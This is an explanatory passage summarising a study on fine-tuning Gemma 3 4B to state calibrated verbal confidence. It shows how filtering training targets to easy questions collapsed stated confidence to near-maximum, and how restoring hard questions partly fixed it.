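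A model's stated confidence can also become uniform because of the targets used to train it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence accurately. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, Cacioli drew ten answers from the model and set a confidence target from the number that were correct, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. For 963 of those, all ten answers were right, so the target was 95%.

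| | Near-maximum stated confidence | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.7% | 57.2% | 0.554 |
| Filtered questions | 98.4% | 49.6% | 0.509 |
| All 2,000 questions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.774 |

With the filtered questions, the model stated near-maximum confidence for almost everything, and its confidence predicted whether its answers were correct about as well as chance. Stating high confidence everywhere gives a low NLL when nearly every target is "95%", and memorising individual questions plays no part in this.

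After Cacioli put the difficult questions back, the model also learned to state low confidence. This was an unplanned follow-up on one small model, and the stated confidence was still crude. Nearly all the values were either 5% or 95%, and the answers were right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Before any fine-tuning, the model's token probabilities held information about its mistakes that its stated confidence left out. The entropy of its first answer token separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for its stated confidence.
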